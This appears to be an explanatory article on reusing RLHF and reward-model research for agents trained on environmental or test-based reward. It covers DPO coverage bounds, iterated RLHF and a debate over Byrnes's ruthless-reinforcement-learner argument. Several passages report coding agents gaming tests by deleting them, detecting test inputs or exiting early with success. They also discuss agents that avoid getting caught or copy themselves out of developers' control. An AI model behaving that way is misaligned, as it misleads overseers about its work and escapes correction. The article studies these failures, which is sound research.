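# Reusing reward-modeling and human-feedback research for agents trained on environmental reward

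## Reward from human judgement and reward from the environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. When developers began to train language models this way, around 2019, they mostly got the reward from people, who read pairs of answers and marked the better one. Developers now increasingly compute the reward from what happens after the agent acts, such as whether code passes its tests. Most research on reward models, preference learning and human correction comes from work with human raters, so anyone preparing to train an agent on measured outcomes has to find out which results still hold.

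### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The policy is the rule for choosing between them, which gives each action a probability in each state. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete run of the task. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to reward, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold.

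In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected total reward over an episode of $T$ steps,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much late rewards count against early ones.

A thermometer reading determines the thermostat's reward, so nobody has to judge its work. This is an environmental reward, meaning one computed from what happened after the agent acted. People still chose the target and the two degrees of tolerance.

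### Reward from human comparisons

No instrument can measure how good a summary is or how tactful a reply is. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed around problems like these, where the goal is hard to specify. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of agents playing Atari games, and used predictions of those preferences as the reward for training the agents. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022.

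The recipe starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces pairs of answers to a large set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), and human raters choose the answer they prefer in each pair. Developers then train a reward model, a function that predicts how a human would rate an output. They usually build it from the same language model, adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number.

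The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects that number to the raters' choices. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{with}\quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair that means minimizing

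$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same formula and mentions a variant in which raters may also declare a tie.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward-model score of 4 has no meaning by itself, unlike a temperature or a count of passed tests. This causes difficulty when adding a reward-model score to a sensor reading.

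In the last step the reward model takes the raters' place. The policy starts as a copy of the instruction-following model and answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. Developers do not let this run freely, because the reward model is only a stand-in. It supplies the proxy reward, the one the agent trains on. What the developers care about is the true reward, the value of the outcome to the people who set the task. Push hard enough on the proxy and training reaches overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which training started:

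$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained policy's own answers. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy but leaves less room to increase reward.

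RLHF also simplifies the reinforcement learning problem. In the standard setup, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, which gets a single score and has no influence on the next prompt. The thermostat, by contrast, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the temperature at the next step. Agents that use tools are like the thermostat, so a result from RLHF may fail to carry over to them because their episodes are structured differently, regardless of who or what supplies the reward.

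### Reward from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects the agent's work. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in late 2024 while working on Tülu 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used RLVR on a modest scale, in a final training stage with about 10,000 prompts, to improve skills such as mathematics.

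The procedure is shorter than that of RLHF. Developers collect tasks whose results a program can check. The policy attempts each task, typically several times. The verifier compares the final answer with a known one, or runs a test suite, and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less so. In the RLHF objective above, a fixed function $v(x,y)$ replaces the learned $r_\theta(x,y)$. The method scales well because nobody has to collect comparisons.

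Developers have to choose tasks of the right difficulty. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. To find useful tasks, Gui measured how much the reward varied over repeated attempts at the same task.

The word "verifiable" can mislead, because a verifier establishes only that the work passed a check, and the check is still a proxy for the intended task. An answer key accepts a correct number reached through faulty reasoning, and a test suite tries a program on only some inputs. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the intended task, and it can happen with a verifier as well as with a reward model.

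### Silver and Sutton's case for grounded reward

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of reward somewhat differently, by whether anyone has seen an action's consequences when its reward is set. David Silver worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

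Under what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, an expert judges whether an agent's action is good, or picks the best of several. For example, the expert might rate a health agent's advice before anybody has followed it. A grounded reward instead measures an effect of the action in the environment. The health agent's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's might be the student's exam results. Silver and Sutton think the supply of such signals is practically unlimited, and list profit, error rates, crop yields and energy consumption among many others.

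Their main argument is that human prejudgement limits how well an agent can perform. If an agent tries a strategy that works better than any the rater knows, but that looks wrong to the rater, the rater marks it down and training makes it less likely. Such an agent, they write, "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". With a grounded reward, the strategy gets credit because it worked. They also argue that an agent trained to reason from the human thoughts and expert answers of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

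The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it puts the ceiling at what raters can recognize, which may be well above what they can do themselves. People often recognize a good proof or design that they could not have produced. Silver and Sutton's evidence comes from AlphaZero, which found new strategies for chess and Go, and AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. In both cases the check on success is about as reliable as a check can be, since the rules of a game determine who won and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Heart rate and sleep are much looser measures of health, and success at Go gives little reason to think that an agent optimizing them would outdo a good doctor. Silver and Sutton themselves say that the earlier agents never moved from closed problems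 with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. A grounded reward replaces the limits of the rater's foresight with those of the measuring instrument, and which is worse will depend on the task.

Grounded reward can still come from people. If a user bakes a cake from the agent's recipe and reports that it tasted good, Silver and Sutton count the report as grounded, because the user is describing an effect. The same goes for a user who reports how tired an exercise left them, or how bad a headache is. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging, so that feedback is not grounded. A developer who moves to environmental reward can therefore keep using human feedback, but has to check whether people give it before or after the agent's action has had its effect.

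Some rewards are hard to classify as human judgement or environmental feedback. Silver and Sutton include "likes" among their grounded signals, but a person may like a piece of advice before acting on it, which makes the like resemble prejudgement. RLVR is also a borderline case. A program's failure when run is clearly a consequence of what the agent wrote, but a match with an expert's answer key is less clearly one, and Silver and Sutton describe training on expert-determined answers as part of the era of human data. In both cases, people made their judgements in advance, when they wrote the tests or the key, and those same judgements can then be used to score any number of the agent's attempts.

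They acknowledge that the change carries risks. Agents that act on their own over long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in, and a move away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They hope that developers can correct a bad reward function as its effects appear, for instance by letting users' feedback adjust how it weighs the signals, but they add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

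### How far the shift has gone

By late 2026, automatic checks were the usual source of reward for language-model agents. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), which describes the training of a terminal-based coding agent, calls reinforcement learning with verifiable outcomes the dominant recipe for such agents. The computing power used for this training has grown quickly. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the method famous, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. In 2026, a single experiment in research on scaling these methods can take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours, and the upper figure is about two-thirds of the total for R1's reinforcement learning stage. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their full recipes, so figures like these come from the developers who do.

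The reward still depends partly on judgement. The last stage of R1's training mixed verifiable rewards with reward models fitted to preferences. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks on which the reward depends on test results, regression checks and a judge (in such systems usually another language model) that examines the submitted patch. For tool use, in more than 150 simulated domains, the training code inspects the final state of a database or other environment, and a judge assesses whether that state matches what the user wanted. The judge is there because a database check can confirm that a booking exists but miss that the customer asked for a different day.

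Two new companies want to go much further. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Huang and Lin, writing on behalf of one of its investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say it is building a system that learns everything from its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning for as long as it runs.

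These aims are little evidence of what will work, but they show how much of the RLHF toolkit depends on starting from a pretrained model. An agent with no pretraining has no competent reference policy, so the usual KL penalty would keep it close to random behaviour.

### A coding agent and a fitness agent

This section uses two examples. The first is a language model that fixes bugs in code. It works inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it the task, runs its commands and returns the output until the model stops issuing commands. According to Gui, developers usually build each task from an old version of a public code repository, a description of a bug, and a set of tests that fail on the old version and pass once someone has fixed the bug. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds tests that already passed and must still pass, so a patch gets no reward if it repairs one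 function but breaks another. Each attempt is an episode. At the end of an episode, the training system runs the tests, which the agent has not seen, and in the simplest version the reward is 1 if all of them pass. The true reward is a correct fix that the project's maintainers would want to keep.

The two rewards differ enough to allow a good deal of reward hacking. Gui's examples include modifying or deleting the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a success status. In Gui's trials, nearly every frontier coding model searched for the published fix when a task proved hard, even though the sandbox no longer contained it. The reward can also be wrong when the agent has not cheated. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that careless construction can produce environments that never run the intended tests.

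The fitness agent, an illustration from Silver and Sutton, here represents agents whose reward comes from sensors. A user asks for help getting fitter. The agent's actions are recommendations, such as a walk, a rest day or an earlier bedtime. Its reward is a function of the heart rate, sleep duration and daily steps that the user's wearable device records. A simple version might be a weighted sum of the fall in resting heart rate, the hours of sleep and the number of steps. The true reward is the user's health, which no device measures. Some medicines lower resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. Walking on an injured knee can keep the step count high for a while, and shaking the tracker also raises it.

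The two agents also learn at very different speeds. A developer can run the coding task in thousands of copies and reset each one after a failure. The fitness agent may wait weeks for its advice to affect the user's resting heart rate. By then many other things in the user's life will have changed, and the developer can't rerun the trial from the same starting point. Silver and Sutton think such delays provide some safety, because they slow down any system that has to learn from the physical world. For developers, the delays mean that most experience with RLVR so far comes from tasks like the coding agent's, where mistakes do little harm and the agent can make many attempts.

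## Checking what a result assumes, and which results need fixed human-labelled data

A developer preparing to train the coding agent or the fitness agent can draw on a large literature about human feedback, but most of it was written with chatbots in mind. The developer can use five questions to help decide whether a given result applies.

1. Does the error come from human labels, or would any proxy have it? Raters get tired and favour long answers, and a test suite does neither. But a test suite is still a proxy, so a result about optimizing an imperfect measure too hard applies to it as well.
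2. Does the method need a fixed dataset? Many RLHF methods learn from comparisons that people made once, before training. An agent that learns from its environment keeps producing behaviour that nobody has compared.
3. Does it need a trusted reference policy? Some guarantees hold only in the neighbourhood of a model that already behaves acceptably, and an agent trained from scratch has no such model.
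4. Does it place the evaluator beyond the agent's reach? A chatbot in training can't edit its reward model. The coding agent may be able to edit its tests.
5. Does it treat the task as one short action? RLHF theory usually counts a whole answer as a single action. The fitness agent acts for months, and its early advice changes the situation in which it gives later advice.

An unfavourable answer rarely makes a result useless, but it tells the developer what to check again.

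Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to compression. Any evaluator reduces a rich goal to a simple score, so very different pieces of work can get the same score, and training then finds the ones that are easiest to produce. They argue that this holds whether the score comes from people, an AI judge or a program, but that the usual form of cheating depends on the source. In their classification, preference training mostly encourages surface features such as length and flattery, RLVR encourages guessed answers with made-up reasoning, and agents with tools may rewrite tests or tamper with logs. They call the account a hypothesis, and it gives no way to predict how bad the problem will be for a particular proxy. A simple score can sometimes capture the whole goal, as the result of a game of Go does for the programmers of a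 Go agent.

### Direct preference optimization and coverage

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective of RLHF. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes that objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

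where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But the equation also works in the other direction, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the ordinary reward-model loss, with the policy in the reward model's place:

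$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The policy never has to generate an answer during training, which makes DPO much cheaper than RLHF.

The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Importance of Online Data*, using a case with three possible answers, of which the reference policy gives only two. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and raters choose A over B three times in four. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives A three times as often as B. This is true of a policy that gives A 75% of the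 time and B 25%, but also of one that gives A 7.5% of the time, B 2.5% and C 90%. If C is a patch that deletes the tests, the second policy deletes them 90% of the time and still has the minimum loss.

RLHF with the same comparisons avoids this failure because it samples answers from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them, so any use of C carries an infinite penalty. This protection depends on the quality of the reference policy, and it would also rule out an excellent fix that the reference policy never produces.

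Song and colleagues express the difference through coverage, an idea from research on learning from fixed logs of experience. A reference policy covers another policy with constant $\kappa$ if no answer is more than $\kappa$ times as probable under the other policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's own answers. The gap between the trained policy and the best one is then at most of the order of

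$$\kappa_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad \kappa_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF},$$

where $\kappa_{\text{all}}$ has to hold for every possible policy, and $\kappa_{\text{near}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The RLHF bound also assumes that the reward model's scores have an upper and a lower limit.

Both constants can be enormous. $\kappa_{\text{all}}$ is at least the number of possible answers, because some answer must have a probability no higher than one divided by that number. For answers of ten tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is $10^{50}$. The other constant is never larger, but Song and colleagues note that it can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. RLHF's guarantee is therefore better, but it may still be too weak to be useful. A coding agent that writes thousands of tokens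 over many commands is about the worst case for both guarantees.

In practice, neural networks generalize, and the damage is milder than the theory allows. Song and colleagues built a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons but computes a KL penalty on unlabelled answers freshly sampled from the policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. So part of DPO's weakness came from training without samples from the current policy, and adding them required no extra labels.

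Collecting fresh labels during training helps further. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that works in rounds, where the current policy produces pairs of answers, a judge labels them, and the next policy trains on the result. If the first round is large enough to move the policy toward the target, the second round's answers are more informative, and so on. In the paper's simplified setting, where the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the number of labels needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a fixed dataset. For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 5 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

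Experiments show a smaller advantage for fresh labels. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, with a reward model supplying the labels. Before this training, the model had a win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge and corrects for answer length. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised the win rate to 41.3%. Training with fresh labels raised it to 39.8% after one round and 45.4% after three.

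DPO is much less useful for the coding agent. It is designed to avoid training a reward model and sampling repeatedly, but a test suite can score new attempts, and the developer has to sample attempts anyway. The developer could pair a passing attempt with a failing one and run DPO on the pair, but RLVR uses the test result directly.

The coverage result applies to environmental reward better than the algorithm does, because it concerns fixed data and has little to do with who labelled it. A developer who can't wait weeks for each of the fitness agent's rewards may train on records from past users. Those rewards would be environmental, but if no past user combined fasting with hard exercise, the developer can't learn from the records what happens to someone who does.

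### What comparisons can identify about a reward

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so even unlimited comparisons would not fully determine the reward. Song and colleagues point out that a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly may still differ from the true reward by a constant $c(x)$ that varies from prompt to prompt. This does no harm for a chatbot, whose episodes end after one answer.

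A constant added to the reward in some states can do a great deal of harm when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose raters compare possible next commands for a coding agent, always from the same state of the repository. The fitted reward might include an extra point in every state where the bug is still there. The raters' choices can't reveal that point, because it doesn't change the ranking of commands within each state. But the agent collects it at every step on which it leaves the bug unfixed. Comparing complete attempts at the same task avoids the problem, because the constant is the same for every attempt.

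The scale of the reward causes another problem, because the gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose. A trivial but obvious flaw can therefore open a wider gap than a serious but subtle one. Song and colleagues observe that perfectly consistent preferences correspond to an unbounded reward. For example, if someone converts test results into comparisons where a passing patch always beats a failing one, no finite gap fits the data. The formula also excludes circular preferences, such as a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

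A measured reward has none of these ambiguities, and unlike a comparison, it can show that two plans both failed. The remaining uncertainty is how the measured reward relates to the true reward, and repeating the same measurement won't resolve it.

### Accuracy benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually check a reward model by having it score pairs of answers that people have compared, then counting how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, is a well-known collection of such pairs. This method needs a fixed, human-labelled dataset, and it measures accuracy on answers that another model wrote.

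High accuracy on randomly chosen pairs can hide the errors that matter most in training. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, except that it gives the top score to one kind of worthless answer, which makes up one answer in a thousand. It is still right on at least 99.8% of random pairs. But if we generate a thousand answers and keep the one with the highest score, that answer has a 63% chance of being worthless, and reinforcement learning searches far more widely than that.

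Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) make a related criticism in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The usual comparison of average scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, so they compared the whole distribution of scores. The mismatch between the learned reward and the reference judgement shrank at first, then grew as the policy moved further from its starting point. It grew fastest in the first round of training.

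The same caution applies to a verifier. A developer might run the coding agent's test suite on a thousand ordinary patches and find that its results nearly always match the maintainers' judgments. This check is useful because a suite that fails it is unusable. But few ordinary patches are written to fool the tests, and the suite may be less accurate on the trained agent's patches if many of them are.

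### Noise and disagreement among raters

Some of the human-feedback literature deals with raters who make mistakes. A simple correction changes the formula for the probability of a choice. In their 2017 work on Atari games, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which gives

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05.$$

Without an allowance for rater error, one careless click on an obvious pair would badly distort the scores. Developers can also collect several labels for each pair or estimate each rater's reliability.

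Much of this becomes unnecessary when a program supplies the reward. Kim and colleagues' analysis gives an idea of how much less data is needed when training uses numerical reward differences instead of sampled votes. With votes, the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. With numerical differences, it falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the same reduction takes ten times as much. However, more data cannot bring the error below a floor set by the reward model's own error.

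Like human ratings, measurements can have random or systematic errors. Some tests occasionally fail on correct code, and running them several times corrects for this. But if a wearable reads low whenever its strap is loose, taking more readings won't correct the error. Methods that average over raters can also reduce random measurement error, but they don't correct systematic error.

Disagreement between users is harder to remove. One user of the fitness agent would give up an hour of sleep for faster progress, and another wouldn't. RLHF combines such differences into one score, which Wang and colleagues list among the causes of its errors. A weighted sum of heart rate, sleep and steps also combines them, but the developer has fixed the weights in advance, and there is no dataset of conflicting votes to show that people disagreed. Methods for representing different groups of raters are therefore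 still useful for choosing the weights, even though the reward itself comes from a sensor.

### Reward models that go stale

A reward model learns from an early policy's answers. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, and its scores become less reliable while the policy is still being trained on them. The usual remedy is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again.

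Wolf and colleagues studied this over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. Instead of human raters, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which they treated as the true reward, to label answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. When they restarted the policy from its original checkpoint in each round and used fresh labels, the true reward stayed positive even beyond that KL divergence.

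Training on the old and new comparisons together worked better than training on the new ones alone. A reward model trained only on the latest behaviour may no longer give low scores to earlier bad behaviour. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

Restarting each round from the original checkpoint was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the last policy, training never recovered from the early damage, and the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had improved. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy having too little variety left to explore alternatives. Kim and colleagues warn that if each round measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, the effect of the reward accumulates,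 and after enough rounds the policy gives only the top-scoring answer. One method of this kind peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five.

These experiments show what fresh labels can recover when the labeller is consistent and the policy can't influence it. Real raters are less consistent and easier to influence. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots. This is compatible with Wolf's results, because the labeller in that simulation defined the true reward and so had no blind spots.

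A test suite doesn't go stale in the same sense, because it has no training data for the agent's patches to drift away from. But people wrote the tests with certain mistakes in mind, and the agent may learn to make others. The equivalent of collecting fresh labels is to inspect recent work that passed the tests and add new tests to catch any errors they missed. The result about starting policies probably carries over too. If the coding agent has learned to make programs exit early with a success status, repairing the tests may not be enough, and the developer should expect to go back to a checkpoint from before the agent learned to do this.

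### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, makes a much wider claim about what will fail to carry over. He works on the safety of hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would learn mainly by reinforcement. He agrees that language models, especially those from before RLVR, generally seem nice and are probably not hiding anything. But he thinks this comes from imitation in pretraining and gives little reason to trust a system whose abilities come from reinforcement learning.

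Byrnes argues that when a language model does something skilful, it is almost entirely because a person would have written something similar. He illustrates this with invented numbers for the chance that a model solves a hard proof: $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. On those figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement. The model picks up human habits along with human skill, and kindness in ordinary text is seldom the first step of a betrayal. RLHF then makes the kind behaviour more frequent, which Byrnes describes as "a gentle thumb on the scale".

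A pure reinforcement learner would get no such inheritance. If it watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it doesn't come to want to queue as other people do, because its wants come from its reward. Byrnes expects such an agent to treat people like any other part of its surroundings unless someone designs a reward that makes kindness worthwhile in itself, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

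Byrnes thinks that training a reward model on examples of good and bad behaviour and giving it to the new agent would fail, because RLHF works only when the optimization is mild. A language model optimized too hard against its reward model produces gibberish, which is harmless. A strong reinforcement learner needs hard optimization to become competent, so it would competently exploit the reward model's errors. Such a reward also can't distinguish an agent that avoids bad actions from one that avoids getting caught. New labels don't solve this, because they come too late to correct an irreversible action, such as an agent copying itself out of its developers' control.

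Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that he expects many or most of the techniques he works on to transfer, including RLHF, interpretability and control (limiting the harm that an untrusted model can do). He also thinks that if the kind of agent Byrnes discusses arrives, developers will probably build it with language models as components. The move away from imitation would then be gradual, and at each stage developers could test their methods on a system not very different from the last. This is a reasonable expectation about how engineers work, but it doesn't cover an agent with no pretraining, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence's investor describes.

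Another commenter pointed to progress on reward hacking. Claude 3.7 visibly cheated on some tasks, and Claude 4 cheated much less after Anthropic worked on the problem. Byrnes accepts that developers can train away cheating they can see, but he is concerned about behaviour that first appears when a real opportunity arises.

Byrnes restated his case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), and the most direct challenge to it came in the discussion that followed. One commenter thought it more likely than not that a good character, instilled early and maintained by further training, would survive long-horizon reinforcement learning. The discussion also included the point that people often pursue a narrow goal hard and still notice when it is leading them away from what they care about. Byrnes answered that if a system keeps learning for long enough, its new objective will shape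 more and more of its behaviour and the influence of pretraining will fade. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the pretraining text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that becomes one has to extrapolate its human-like character and may do so badly.

Neither side has measured how fast the influence of pretraining fades. Byrnes's percentages are guesses, as he says, and so are the optimists' probabilities. His evidence that reinforcement learners are ruthless comes largely from game-playing agents that exploited careless scoring rules, which is good evidence for reward hacking but much weaker evidence for deliberate deception. Commenters objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training. This undermines Byrnes's claim that nearly all ability comes from imitation, but he had already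 written that people should worry more if that share grew.

Developers can test part of the dispute on a coding agent that starts from a pretrained model. If Byrnes is right, the agent's honesty in situations that the reward doesn't cover should decline as reinforcement learning continues. A developer can check for this by running the same tests on checkpoints saved during training. Passing them would give some reassurance about the agent's everyday conduct, but little about what it would do with an opportunity that the tests didn't include.

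## Building a reward function from environmental signals and human feedback

A tracker can count steps for the fitness agent, but people have to decide how to weigh an extra thousand steps against an hour of sleep. They can adjust the reward as the agent works, compare samples of its behaviour, or write a reward that the agent treats as a clue to what they meant. They can also give the agent hints along the way without changing its goal.

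### Silver and Sutton's two-level reward

Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a scalar reward. The network can use different signals for different goals, such as step counts for fitness and exam results for learning Spanish. Users also report how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to raise their satisfaction.

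Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimization but give no formula. In a simple version, the network only sets a weight $w_i$ on each measured signal $g_i$. The lower level trains a policy on the weighted sum, and the upper level looks for the weights whose policy leaves the user most satisfied:

$$\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[u], \qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\sum_i w_i\,g_i(s_t)\Big],$$

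where $u$ is the user's reported satisfaction.

This method needs little human feedback, because the agent can learn from thousands of sensor readings between one satisfaction report and the next. However, nobody knows whether a set of weights is good until an agent has trained on it and a user has lived with the result. Developers could pool reports from many users, but the weights would then suit the average user.

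The lower level is already common in recommender systems. In *RecoMind* (2025), for example, the reward for a recommendation is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of user reactions.

The upper level has to keep running because people's goals change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) compares shopping agents that ask questions before acting with agents that learn from the user's reaction afterwards. Asking first avoided many early mistakes. But when users' preferences changed, the agents that relied on questions detected no ambiguity, so they stopped asking and kept acting on outdated beliefs. Feedback after the action corrected those beliefs. A fitness agent should probably both ask before acting and learn from the user's reaction afterwards.

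### Weights for the fitness agent

Suppose the fitness agent can recommend one of two plans, with these made-up results:

| Weekly average | Plan A: moderate walks | Plan B: long walks before dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 3 | 2 |
| Sleep (hours per night) | 7.5 | 6 |
| Steps per day (thousands) | 8 | 14 |

Plan A is better for this user, but if every weight is 1, plan A scores 18.5 and plan B scores 22, so the agent chooses plan B and sends the user out before dawn. If the weight on steps is 0.25, plan A scores 12.5 and plan B scores 11.5. The two plans tie when the weight on steps is about 0.42.

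The tie makes it hard to correct the weight from feedback. Suppose the exhausted user complains and the upper level cuts the weight on steps from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.6. The agent's advice and the user's complaints stay the same. The feedback doesn't show that the weight is moving in the right direction until it falls below 0.42. The upper level could try bigger changes, but each trial may take the user another month.

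The formula can be wrong as well as the weights. A plain weighted sum gives as much reward for steps 19,001 to 20,000 as for the first 1,000. If the reward counts steps only up to 10,000, plan B's score falls to 18 and plan A scores higher even with equal weights.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of changing a reward weight in a real product, the Meta AI chatbot. The team at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would put a heart on a reply, which users did for about one message in a thousand. The team then trained three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

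| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

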